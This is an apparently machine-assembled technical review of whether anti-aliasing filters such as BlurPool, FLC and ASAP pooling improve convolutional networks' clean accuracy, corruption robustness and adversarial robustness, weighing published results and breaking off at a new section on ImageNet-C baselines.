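# Do anti-aliased convolutional networks generalize better and resist corruptions and adversarial attacks?

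## Aliasing, the filters that remove it, and four meanings of "better"

A convolutional neural network classifies an image with layers of small filters. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, called channels, which the next layer's filters slide over. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinearity to each value separately, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

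Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps as they process an image, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the image. One way to do this is to increase the filter's step, or stride. A filter with stride 2 visits every second position along each axis, so its output is the same as that of a stride-1 filter with three quarters of the values discarded. Another way is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The standard advice in signal processing is to apply a smoothing filter before any such reduction, because fine detail can otherwise turn into false coarse structure. This error is called aliasing, and most convolutional networks do nothing to prevent it.

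*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) put the filter back into several standard networks and found that they classified both ordinary and corrupted photographs more accurately. Later papers extended the claim to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Other researchers found that the effects were small, depended on the dataset and training, or were harmful. Researchers also disagree about what causes the gains, because a smoothing filter does more to a network than remove aliasing.

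### How high frequencies fold into low ones

Any row of samples is a sum of waves. Let ω be a wave's frequency in radians per sample. A constant row has ω = 0, and the fastest alternation a grid can hold (+1, −1, +1, −1) has ω = π. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) states the Shannon-Nyquist theorem for periodic signals: sampling at rate s determines the signal uniquely if and only if the signal contains no frequencies at or above s/2. Stride-2 subsampling halves the rate, so the limit drops from π to π/2 radians per original sample.

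Waves above the new limit do not vanish. If x has the spectrum X, and y keeps every second sample of x, then the spectrum of y is

Y(ω) = ½ [X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)]

The formula for a general factor D in Project Rhea's *Downsampling in the Frequency Domain* reduces to this when D = 2. The two terms and the ω/2 can be explained by splitting subsampling into two steps. The first step sets every odd-numbered sample to zero, which is the same as averaging x with a copy of x whose odd-numbered samples are negated. Negating those samples shifts the spectrum by π, which gives the second term. The second step removes the zeroed samples, which doubles every frequency and gives the ω/2.

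The first term is the wanted signal. The second is the upper half of the old spectrum, added to the lower half. The University of Utah's *Class 25 (Resampling)* gives the example of a signal with frequencies up to 3π/4. Subsampling by 2 stretches its spectrum to 3π/2, while the next periodic copy begins at π/2, and the two add together where they overlap. Taking every second sample of a single wave at 3π/4 gives 1, 0, −1, 0, the same values as for a wave at π/4, so no later layer can recover which of the two was in the map.

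Images have two axes, so subsampling creates more aliases than it does in one dimension. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) shows that subsampling an image by d along each axis adds up d² shifted copies of its spectrum. With stride 2, these are one true copy and three aliases. The aliases are harmless only if the map has no content outside the central square of the frequency plane, which is a quarter of its area. A convolution could in principle learn to remove the content in the other three quarters before subsampling, but networks do not reliably do so.

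### Max-pooling a signal and its shifted copy

Zhang's toy example shows the effect in max-pooling, an ordinary operation in a classifier. Max-pooling the row [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] with windows of two and stride 2 gives [0,1,0,1]. Shifting the row by one pixel before pooling changes the output to a constant, [1,1,1,1].

Zhang points out that max-pooling takes a sliding maximum at every position and then subsamples. The sliding maximum of the row is [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1]. Its even positions give [0,1,0,1] and its odd positions give [1,1,1,1], so the maximum treats both versions of the input alike and the subsampling causes the difference. Zhang therefore inserts a blur between the two steps. With weights [1,2,1]/4, the even positions become [.5,1,.5,1] and the odd ones [.75,.75,.75,.75]. The two outputs now differ by .25 at every position, instead of by as much as 1.

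The sliding maximum is the sum of a constant .75, a wave at π/2 and a wave at π. Subsampling folds the wave at π onto the constant, with a sign that depends on the alignment, so the two unblurred outputs average .5 and 1. The [1,2,1] blur removes that wave completely, which brings both averages to .75. It only halves the wave at π/2, which is exactly at the limit of the smaller grid, and the remaining half accounts for all of the difference between the two blurred outputs. A filter that removed everything from π/2 upwards would return .75 at every position for both alignments.

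### From average pooling to a clean cut

Early networks used average pooling, which already contains a filter, since averaging adjacent pairs is the same as blurring with [1,1] and then subsampling. Most designers later moved to max-pooling because it gave better classification accuracy. Zhang's BlurPool adds a filter to max-pooling and strided convolution. It runs the max or the convolution at stride 1, then blurs the result with a small fixed kernel and subsamples. Zhang recommends the weights [1,2,1] or [1,4,6,4,1], applied along both axes.

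A binomial kernel with m weights multiplies a wave of frequency ω by cos(ω/2)^(m − 1). The waves at π/4 and 3π/4 are useful to compare because they become indistinguishable after subsampling. The smaller grid can represent the wave at π/4, and the wave at 3π/4 is its alias.

| Filter before subsampling | Share kept at π/4 (signal) | Share kept at 3π/4 (alias) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain stride 2) | 100% | 100% |
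| [1,1], average pooling | 92% | 38% |
| [1,2,1], BlurPool | 85% | 15% |
| [1,4,6,4,1], BlurPool | 73% | 2% |
| Ideal cut at π/2 | 100% | 0% |

The longest of these kernels nearly eliminates this alias, but it also removes about a quarter of a wave that would not have aliased. So when a network with BlurPool does better than one without, the improvement could come from less aliasing or from smoother features. An experiment that compares only those two networks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

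BlurPool is also usually left out of some layers. Zhang skipped the first convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet (three common architectures) because running it at stride 1, and so at full resolution, takes a lot of computation in a large network. There can also be another reason to skip this layer. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) observe in *Alias-Free Convnets* that no nonlinearity precedes the first reduction in the ConvNeXt architecture, so a filter there amounts to blurring the input image.

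A fixed kernel blurs a smooth sky and a dense texture equally. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with kernels that the network predicts from the feature map, a separate one for each location and each of eight groups of channels. The predicted kernels tend to be flatter, and so blur more, where the map contains fine detail. A softmax makes each kernel's weights positive and makes them sum to one, which ensures that the kernel preserves constants and amplifies no frequency. It does not ensure a low-pass filter, although Zou and colleagues say it does, because a kernel with nearly all its weight in the centre meets the same constraint and filters almost nothing. How much aliasing remains therefore depends on training. The module also adds learned parameters that respond to the input, and these could raise accuracy even without reducing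 aliasing.

Wavelet pooling splits each feature map into a coarse half-size map and several maps of detail, and keeps the coarse one. The simplest wavelet, Haar's, computes the coarse map by averaging adjacent pairs of values, so it is equivalent to average pooling up to a constant factor. Longer wavelets separate low frequencies from high ones more sharply, but any kernel of finite length lets some high frequencies through.

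Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, make that objection to blurring in general. A Gaussian never reaches zero at any frequency, however wide it is, and practical kernels are rarely larger than 7 by 7. A perfect cut would need an infinitely large kernel. Their FLC pooling avoids the kernel by working on the spectrum directly:

1. Take the discrete Fourier transform of each feature map, which turns an M-by-N grid of values into an M-by-N grid of frequencies.
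2. Rearrange that grid so that the low frequencies lie in the middle.
3. Crop it to the central half along each axis, which keeps the frequencies that the smaller map can hold.
4. Undo the rearrangement and apply the inverse transform, which yields a map of half the height and half the width.

FLC pooling needs no tuning, and its downsampling step adds no aliases, but it introduces two other artifacts. The Fourier transform treats a feature map as if its right edge joined its left, so content near one border can leak across to the opposite one. The sharp cutoff in the spectrum also causes ripples in the image, which appear as faint repeated outlines beside strong contours.

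To suppress this ringing, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) introduced ASAP pooling in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*. It multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth bell-shaped curve with its peak at frequency zero, and then crops as FLC pooling does. The window softens the cut but weakens some frequencies that the smaller map could have kept, so ASAP is again partly a blur. On 1,000 images, their aliasing measure averaged 0.26 for max-pooling, 0.17 for plain striding and zero for both FLC pooling and ASAP. Their measure of power spectrum distortion was 185 for ASAP and 240 for FLC pooling. That comparison is very weak evidence for the window, because the standard deviations are above 27,000 and max-pooling, which aliased the most, scored best at 174. The pictures of ringing are better evidence.

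A network with perfect pooling layers still aliases, because its nonlinearities create new high frequencies. Squaring a wave of frequency ω produces one of frequency 2ω, and a polynomial of degree d can widen the band by a factor of d. ReLU widens it without limit because it has a corner at zero. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replaced the activation function with a polynomial of degree 2, enlarged each feature map before applying it, and filtered and shrank the map afterwards. They also had to change the normalisation layers, which slightly reduced accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba kept ReLU and noted that a polynomial of degree 4 approximates it with under 1% mean squared error on normally distributed inputs, so moderate enlarging and blurring removes most of the aliasing. They add that this may not be enough under attack, since an attacker can supply inputs in which high frequencies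 dominate. Most "anti-aliased" networks in this literature filter only at the downsampling layers, so the rest of the network still aliases.

### Four outcomes, and a fifth that stands apart

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images, drawn from the same distribution as the training images, that a network labels correctly. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, or ImageNet, which has 1.2 million in 1,000 classes, usually fed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels. The difference in image size matters because a small image has less resolution to lose and is downsampled fewer times.

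Accuracy on corrupted images is the share of the same test photographs that a network classifies correctly after a program has added noise, blur, artificial snow or compression. ImageNet-C is the standard collection of such images. Its summary score, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a network's error on each of 15 corruptions by the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the same corruption and averages the results, so lower is better.

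Other distribution shifts come from new images, such as photographs collected later, video frames, or drawings of the same objects. A network with higher clean accuracy usually does better on these too, so researchers measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

Accuracy under attack differs from all of these because an attacker searches for a change that harms a particular network, whereas a corruption such as snow is the same for every network. A low-pass filter can weaken random noise because part of the noise lies in the frequencies it removes, but an attacker who knows the filter can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies it lets through. Good results on ImageNet-C are therefore weak evidence that a network will resist attacks.

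Anti-aliasing directly targets shift consistency, which is not one of the four meanings of "better". Shift consistency measures how often a network gives the same label to two shifted copies of an image, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that labeled every image "dog" would score 100% but be useless for telling images apart.

Consistency and accuracy also separate in real networks, though less sharply. Zhang trained a VGG network (an older design with five max-pooling layers) on CIFAR-10 with randomly shifted training images. Adding the strongest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%, while accuracy went from 93.4% to 93.2%. When Zou and colleagues put a fixed 5-by-5 blur into ResNet-101 on ImageNet, consistency rose from 90.6% to 91.8%, accuracy stayed at 77.7%, and accuracy on video frames fell from 67.6% to 67.0%. FLC pooling raised consistency the most, from 86.5%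 to 94.5% on CIFAR-10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 94.7%. In the same comparison, Grabinski and colleagues found no benefit from BlurPool, even in consistency (86.2%), which they attribute to the small images. Zhang's CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with that explanation, though the two papers used different architectures.

Consistency can also improve without removing aliasing. Training on shifted images alone raised the consistency of Zhang's unfiltered VGG from 88.1% to 96.6%. In 2020, Chaman and Dokmanić introduced a layer that chooses its subsampling grid based on the image's content, so the grid moves with the image and the layer keeps the same samples. Michaeli and colleagues explain that the resulting network is completely invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, although it still aliases. This guarantee does not hold for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, where anti-aliasing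 still helps. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) draws the same contrast. Such networks are a useful control because they have this shift invariance without the removal of aliasing.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack needs a limit, ε, on how much it can change the image, or the attacker could replace the whole picture. Under the L-infinity norm, ε limits the change to each colour value separately. The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows every value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and 0.5 is a common choice when colour values run from 0 to 1. A result under one norm does not carry over to the other because the two limits allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, well over 0.5, while an L2 limit of 0.5 would let a single value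 change by half its range, far more than 8/255.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method, FGSM, spends the budget in one step. With x the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), the attacked image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each colour value to raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction, which would be the best possible attack under the L-infinity norm if the loss were a linear function of the image. The loss is nonlinear, so FGSM often misses stronger attacks nearby.

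Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Restarts from random points reduce the chance of getting stuck. Grabinski and colleagues test with 50 steps of 2/255 and 10 restarts. The attack's strength depends on the number of steps and restarts, so two PGD accuracies with the same ε may not be comparable.

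AutoAttack combines several attacks, including Square Attack and adaptive versions of PGD. Square Attack changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs, so it helps detect gradient masking, in which PGD fails because the network's gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers usually check claims of robustness with AutoAttack.

Adversarial training is the main defence. At each step the trainer attacks the current network and then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. Formally, it seeks the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

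min over θ of max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)

Approximating the inner maximum takes a lot of computation. On one graphics card, Grabinski and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for standard training, 27.3 with FGSM (including early stopping) and 115.4 with PGD. FGSM is much faster than PGD, but a network trained on it can abruptly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

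## Clean accuracy: how large the gain is and where it comes from

On ImageNet, Zhang found that three BlurPool kernels raised accuracy in all nine networks he tried, by between 0.03 and 1.95 percentage points. This is surprising because these kernels are low-pass filters, which discard information and so might be expected to lower a classifier's accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy without blur | Gain with [1,1] | Gain with [1,2,1] | Gain with [1,4,6,4,1] |
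| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.55% | +0.69 | +0.35 | +0.03 |
| VGG16 | 71.59% | +0.56 | +0.61 | +0.74 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 73.36% | +0.65 | +0.55 | +0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74% | +1.65 | +1.95 | +1.64 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | +1.16 | +1.03 | +0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16% | +0.65 | +0.67 | +0.88 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | +0.45 | +0.76 | +0.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | +0.61 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
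| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | +0.75 | +0.71 | +0.62 |

Adding a fixed blur, which has no learned parameters, raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the depth from 50 layers to about 100, as in ResNet-101, adds 1.2 points, so the blur gives more than half the benefit of the extra layers.

In these comparisons, Zhang trained only the blurred networks, using PyTorch's standard schedules, and took the unblurred ones pre-trained. Any improvement due to a difference in training set-up, such as a newer software version, would therefore count as a gain from blurring. It would also raise the accuracy of every blurred network, so 27 positive results out of 27 are weaker evidence than they seem. The choice of code can change accuracy by a similar amount. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) got 76.49%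 from an unblurred ResNet-50 with TensorFlow's official code, 0.33 points above Zhang's baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the benefit depended on whether the training images were shifted. Without shifted training images, the five-weight kernel raised a VGG network's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.2%. Training on shifted images without blur raised it slightly more, to 93.4%. Blurring did not help when the network was trained on shifted images. On randomly shifted test images, the unblurred VGG scored 93.8%, and the six blurred versions scored between 93.2% and 93.7%. This loss could be mostly noise, because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images and each accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Similarly, the longest kernel raised a DenseNet's accuracy from 93.0% to 94.5% without shifted training images, but only from 94.4% to 94.5% with them.

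Zhang describes the filter as built-in data augmentation, meaning that a network designed to treat shifted copies of an image alike has less to learn from seeing them. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well but explains the ImageNet results poorly, because accuracy improved there even though the standard training recipe already crops each image at a random position.

### A repeat with all networks trained alike

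Zou and colleagues repeated Zhang's experiment with a better baseline while trying to show that their adaptive kernels beat a fixed blur. They used the same hyperparameters and 90-epoch schedule for a plain ResNet-101, for Zhang's blur and for their own module. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) The plain network scored 77.7%. A fixed 3-by-3 blur reached 78.4%, a gain of 0.7 points, close to Zhang's 0.76. A fixed 5-by-5 blur gained nothing, whereas Zhang had found a gain of 0.55 points.

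The smaller experiments by Zou and colleagues agree less well with Zhang's. For a ResNet-18 on images of 112 by 112 pixels, a fixed Gaussian blur raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.7%. In Zhang's table, ResNet-18 gained the most of any network, 1.6 points or more. Zou and colleagues halved the image size and used a baseline from their own set-up, and either change could explain the smaller gain.

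The fixed blur also helped in tasks that need a label for every pixel. It raised average precision for object outlines on the COCO dataset from 36.1 to 36.8. In semantic segmentation, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 78.5% to 79.4% on PASCAL VOC and from 78.5% to 78.9% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

The adaptive module did better than the fixed blur throughout. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-101's accuracy to 79.0%, a gain of 1.3 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that the module can't serve as a test of aliasing because it adds capacity. It also increases the network's processing time from 4.3 to 6.4 milliseconds per image.

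Zou and colleagues tried to rule out extra capacity as the source of the gain by widening a ResNet-18 from 12.17 to 12.90 million parameters. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, to 67.7%, while their full module reached 68.0% with 12.60 million. But the plain ResNet-18 scored 66.5% in the same experiments, which suggests that the network they widened already contained some version of the module. If so, the result shows that extra width adds little on top of the module, but it doesn't show what the module's own layers contribute.

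In the same experiments, accuracy was 66.7% when the module predicted a single kernel for the whole image, no better than with the fixed Gaussian. Predicting a separate kernel at each location raised it to 67.7%, so most of the advantage comes from varying the kernel across the image. Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to selective blurring, but a kernel that changes with the content also lets the network choose which neighbouring values to pass on.

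### Layers that cannot learn to filter

An extra blur would be redundant wherever a convolution can learn to do the same filtering. Vasconcelos and colleagues worked out where in a network convolutions can learn this and predicted that blurring would help most in the remaining places.

They trace the signal back from each subsampling step to the last operation that could have introduced high frequencies. This is usually a nonlinearity, but it can also be a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output and so carries high frequencies around any filter the block has learned. The operations between that point and the subsampling form the "aliasing critical path", the last chance to remove frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent.

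ResNet has four kinds of critical path:

- The first layer is a 7-by-7 convolution with stride 2, large enough to learn a reasonable low-pass filter.
- A max-pooling layer follows, with no trainable filter between the maximum and the subsampling.
- Later blocks that halve the map do so with a 3-by-3 convolution, which can learn a rough low-pass filter.
- The skip connections around those blocks must halve the map too, and they use a 1-by-1 convolution with stride 2.

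The 1-by-1 convolutions are the clear failure. A filter of width one has a flat spectrum, so it scales all frequencies by the same factor and training cannot turn it into a low-pass filter.

To test the prediction, Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed binomial blur kernels of 3, 5 or 7 weights to a ResNet-50, at one type of location at a time, and trained each version for 90 epochs with three random seeds. They blurred before the nonlinearity, whereas Zhang blurs after it. They reasoned that high frequencies from a nonlinearity are harmless until the next subsampling step, and that the layers in between may be able to use them. The accuracies below are for a blur placed directly after the given layer. The unblurred network scored 76.49%.

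| Place of the blur | 3 weights | 5 weights | 7 weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strided skip connections | 77.15% | 77.12% | 76.83% |
| Strided convolutions in blocks | 76.88% | 76.83% | 76.74% |
| Max-pooling | 76.56% | 76.43% | 76.35% |
| First layer (7-by-7) | 76.10% | 75.72% | 75.47% |
| Every convolutional layer | 73.91% | 70.71% | 68.00% |

Blurring at the skip connections gave the largest gain from any single location, 0.66 points, as expected from the argument. Blurring at every strided location except the first layer raised accuracy by 0.98 points, to 77.47%. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was 0.06 for the plain network and 0.12 for this one. Accuracy was lowest, about 61%, with seven-weight blurs both before and after every convolution.

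The last row of the table shows that blurring by itself does not improve a ResNet. But this control is crude because it applies dozens of blurs, while the successful versions apply a few. A single blur at a layer that does not subsample would have been a fairer comparison.

The loss in accuracy from blurring at the first layer also has two possible causes. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the 7-by-7 kernel can already filter, so a second filter only removes useful detail. But blurring at that layer amounts to blurring the photograph, which could reduce accuracy even if the learned kernel let plenty of aliasing through.

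EfficientNet-B0 offers a second test. Its strided blocks have no parallel skip connection and contain 3-by-3 filters, so it lacks the 1-by-1 bottleneck. If the argument is right, blurring should help it less than it helps ResNet. Blurring raised its accuracy from 76.40% to 76.65% with the 3-weight kernel and to 76.58% with the 5-weight one. These gains are smaller, as predicted, but other differences between the networks could also explain them. EfficientNet uses Swish, a smooth activation function that creates weaker high frequencies than ReLU. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that the automated search that designed EfficientNet may have favoured layouts with less aliasing.

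The strided 1-by-1 skip connections may explain most of the gain in ResNets, but they can't be the only source. In Zhang's results, MobileNet-v2, which has no strided skip connections, gained 0.6 to 0.8 points, about as much as ResNet-50. VGG, which has no skip connections, gained a similar amount from blurring its five max-pooling layers, while ResNet-50 gained only 0.07 points from blurring its only max-pooling layer. Some of the gain Zhang measured may also come from his use of pretrained baselines.

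### Trained classifiers alias anyway

A network with room for a low-pass filter may not learn one in training. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, measured aliasing at each of the seven points where a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet subsamples. For each frequency in the map after subsampling, they counted a contribution from the map before subsampling as significant if it exceeded a tenth of the largest amplitude in the subsampled map's spectrum. They called the frequency aliased if any significant contribution came from outside the range that the smaller grid can represent.

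By this measure, roughly half of the frequency components were aliased. In most of those, several significant contributions had added together, which makes the original signal harder to recover. Aliasing was more common in the last layers. Early layers had more components too weak to count, which is compatible with the claim that the large first kernel does some filtering. The exact proportions depend on the threshold.

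Ribeiro and Schön then compared images that the network classified correctly with images that it misclassified. The amount of aliasing was almost identical in the two groups, and they infer that aliasing during inference has little to do with whether the network classifies an ordinary test image correctly. This is evidence against the simplest account of how aliasing causes errors, in which the network misclassifies a particular image because that image's features alias badly. It is weaker evidence against the idea that aliasing lowers accuracy overall, because the two groups would still show similar amounts of aliasing if it affected all images about equally or made useful features harder to learn during training.

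A toy experiment by the same researchers suggests how networks can perform well despite aliasing. They generated 32-by-32 wave patterns with 400 different frequencies and trained networks to tell them apart. A 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% on noisy patterns even though more than half of its internal frequency components aliased. The task would have been impossible if subsampling had merged the frequencies that alias to each other. Adding channels improved performance on noisy patterns, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön hypothesize that different channels mix the aliased frequencies in different ways, so later layers can combine the channels to work out which frequency was present. This weakens one step of the critical-path argument, because a network that cannot prevent aliasing may still be able to undo much of it.

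Zhang tested whether training would preserve an existing low-pass filter. The blur kernels in a VGG on CIFAR-10 started from their usual weights, and training could change them as long as they stayed symmetric. Accuracy held steady, but shift consistency dropped from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight kernel. Training for classification evidently puts little pressure on a network to keep such a filter, at least on CIFAR-10 with shifted training images.

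### Longer training and stronger augmentation

After 90 epochs of training, blurring raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points. After 180 epochs, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured 77.36% without blurring and 77.76% with it, a gain of 0.40 points. The plain network at 180 epochs nearly matched the blurred one at 90. Part of the 0.98-point gain may therefore come from faster learning, which matters less in longer training runs. However, the 180-epoch runs follow another project's public code, so they may differ from the 90-epoch runs in more than the number of epochs.

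The other project, RandAugment, applies random transformations to the training images. With RandAugment and 180 epochs, the gain was larger again, but the 2021 paper gives two different figures for it. In the main text, accuracy rises from 77.32% without blurring to 78.45% with it, a gain of 1.13 points. In an appendix, it rises from 77.38% to 78.85%, a gain of 1.47 points.

An earlier version of the work probably explains the discrepancy. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020) lists the same 78.85% for a network with both blurring and smooth activation functions, next to a baseline with neither. The larger figure would then combine the effects of two changes. The error rates in the 2021 paper allow a fairer comparison. With RandAugment in both networks, blurring reduced the error from 22.8% to 21.6% when both used ReLU,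 and from 21.9% to 21.2% when both used Swish, a gain of only 0.7 points.

EfficientNet-B0 did not show the same boost from augmentation. With RandAugment, blurring raised its accuracy from 76.98% to 77.17%, a gain of 0.19 points that is hard to distinguish from zero given the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.10.

Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for the source of the ResNet gain by deleting one sixteenth of the spectrum at a time from the test images. The blurred network beat the plain one whichever band was missing. The network with RandAugment alone beat the plain one only when the lowest frequencies were missing. They conclude that removing aliasing improves features across the whole spectrum. But the blurred network was already 0.4 points ahead on intact images, and removing one high-frequency band barely changes how a photograph looks, so one would expect the blurred network to stay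 ahead for most bands anyway.

### Rival explanations for the gain

Zhang attributes the ImageNet results to regularisation, meaning that the blur restricts the network in a way that reduces overfitting. There is some support for this in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the trainable filters of the blurred networks also became smoother, and more so with stronger blurs.

The pattern of gains suggests that the blur does not act as a regulariser. A small network usually overfits less than a large one, yet among Zhang's ResNets the smallest gained most and the largest gained least. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to overfit, yet the gain shrank. RandAugment is also a regulariser, so the blur should have helped less when combined with it, but in ResNet-50 the gain grew. These comparisons are not decisive, because each changes other things as well. Training accuracy would be a more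 direct test, since a regulariser normally lowers accuracy on the training images while raising it on new ones.

The gain might also come from the extra computation that BlurPool does at full resolution. This adds modestly to the running time of a small VGG (12.3% with the largest blur), but it might improve the features regardless of aliasing. That is possible in Zhang's design because ReLU comes before the blur, so each output averages several rectified values, which an ordinary strided convolution cannot do.

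Vasconcelos and colleagues place the blur next to the convolution, with no nonlinearity in between. Both operations are linear, so one can blur first and then compute the convolution only at the positions that subsampling keeps. The output is the same, except near the borders of the map for kernels larger than 1 by 1. Since this design gained at least as much accuracy as Zhang's, the gain does not require computing the convolution at full resolution.

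When blurring before a convolution and blurring after it compute the same function of the same weights, they also have the same gradients. This rules out the suggestion by Vasconcelos and colleagues that blurring after the convolution works better because it smooths the gradients during training. At the skip connections, where the 1-by-1 kernels make the match exact, the two orders should differ only by chance unless some other operation sits between the convolution and the blur. With a three-weight blur, accuracy was 77.05% for blurring first and 77.15% for blurring second; with a seven-weight blur, it was 77.07% and 76.83%. The 0.24-point gap between equivalent networks in the seven-weight case gives a rough idea of how much noise remains after averaging three runs.

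Max-pooling is different because taking a maximum is not linear. Accuracy was 76.56% with the blur after the maximum and 76.00% with the blur before it. Zhang found a similar drop on CIFAR-10, from 93.2% to 92.6%, when the blur came first. The order changes both the features and the gradients here, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

Part of the gain over a network with no blur could still come from how gradients spread during training. A strided 1-by-1 convolution passes gradients back to only one position in four, while a blur spreads them over all positions. Separating this effect from that of reduced aliasing would require training a network that blurs only in the backward pass.

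A blur also widens the receptive field, the area of the image that influences each output. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether this helps by using a variant that blurs and subsamples before the trainable convolution, so that the same kernel covers about twice the distance. Accuracy was lower than with a blur after the convolution, at 76.64% versus 76.88% in the strided blocks and 75.27% versus 76.10% in the first layer. A wider receptive field therefore doesn't seem to help in those places, though the variant also applies the trainable filter on a coarser grid, which could itself lower accuracy.

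The variant has no counterpart for 1-by-1 kernels, so the test leaves out the skip connections, which gained the most. A strided skip connection uses only one position in four unless a blur comes first, in which case all four contribute. The benefit of using all four is hard to separate from that of anti-aliasing, even in principle, because the unused positions add information only if the map has frequencies too high for the smaller grid. A useful control would be a fixed kernel of the same size that combines neighbouring positions but lets high frequencies through. If it matched the blur, the benefit would come from using more positions rather than from removing aliases.

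### Where the gain does not appear

If reducing aliasing improves accuracy, FLC pooling should show the gain most clearly, because it removes all the frequencies that cause aliasing when a feature map is downsampled. Grabinski and colleagues tested it in a ResNet-18 variant with standard training on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. They call the change marginal, and with 10,000 test images it could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. Zhang likewise found that blurring did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network was trained on shifted images. The FLC result may not hold for ImageNet's larger images, and ringing from the sharp frequency cutoff may cancel some of the benefit of removing aliasing.

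Arya and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy on chest X-rays. They used B-cos networks, which are designed so that each decision can be traced back to parts of the image, and added filters to get cleaner explanations, not higher accuracy. In detecting pneumonia, ConvNeXt-base was 79.4% accurate without a filter, 79.1% with BlurPool and 79.3% with ASAP pooling, all within one standard deviation over three seeds and five splits of the data. On a second dataset with 14 kinds of abnormality, a ResNet-50's F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms, fell from 44.5 to about 42 with either filter. These networks started from ImageNet weights. If those weights were trained without the filters, the filtered networks had to adapt during fine-tuning, which would put them at a disadvantage.

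In image restoration, a network can avoid aliasing without producing better images. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, built a network for sharpening blurred photographs in which every type of layer avoids aliasing almost completely. When they put ordinary max-pooling back and left the rest unchanged, the network became far more sensitive to small shifts, but the quality of the restored images stayed almost the same, at 32.24 decibels with max-pooling and 32.22 with the alias-free version (higher is better). They contrast this result with the alias-free classifiers of Michaeli and colleagues, in which they say blur pooling caused a significant drop in performance.

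## Common corruptions: what improves and against which baseline

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The last four change the contrast, stretch the image elastically, pixelate it or compress it as a JPEG.

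Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. Averaging the 15 values gives the mCE. A score of 100 means that the network does as badly as AlexNet.

Dividing by AlexNet's error puts easy and hard corruptions on one scale, but it also changes how much each one counts. Zhang's ResNet-50 with the five-weight blur misclassified 31.5% of brightened images (a corruption error of 56) and 64.3% of images with Gaussian noise (a corruption error of 73). AlexNet must have misclassified about 56% of the brightened images and 88% of the noisy ones, so a percentage point of error counts about 1.6 times as much on brightened images as on noisy ones.

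The score also makes no allowance for clean accuracy, so a network can lower its mCE simply by becoming a better classifier.

### A baseline worth five points

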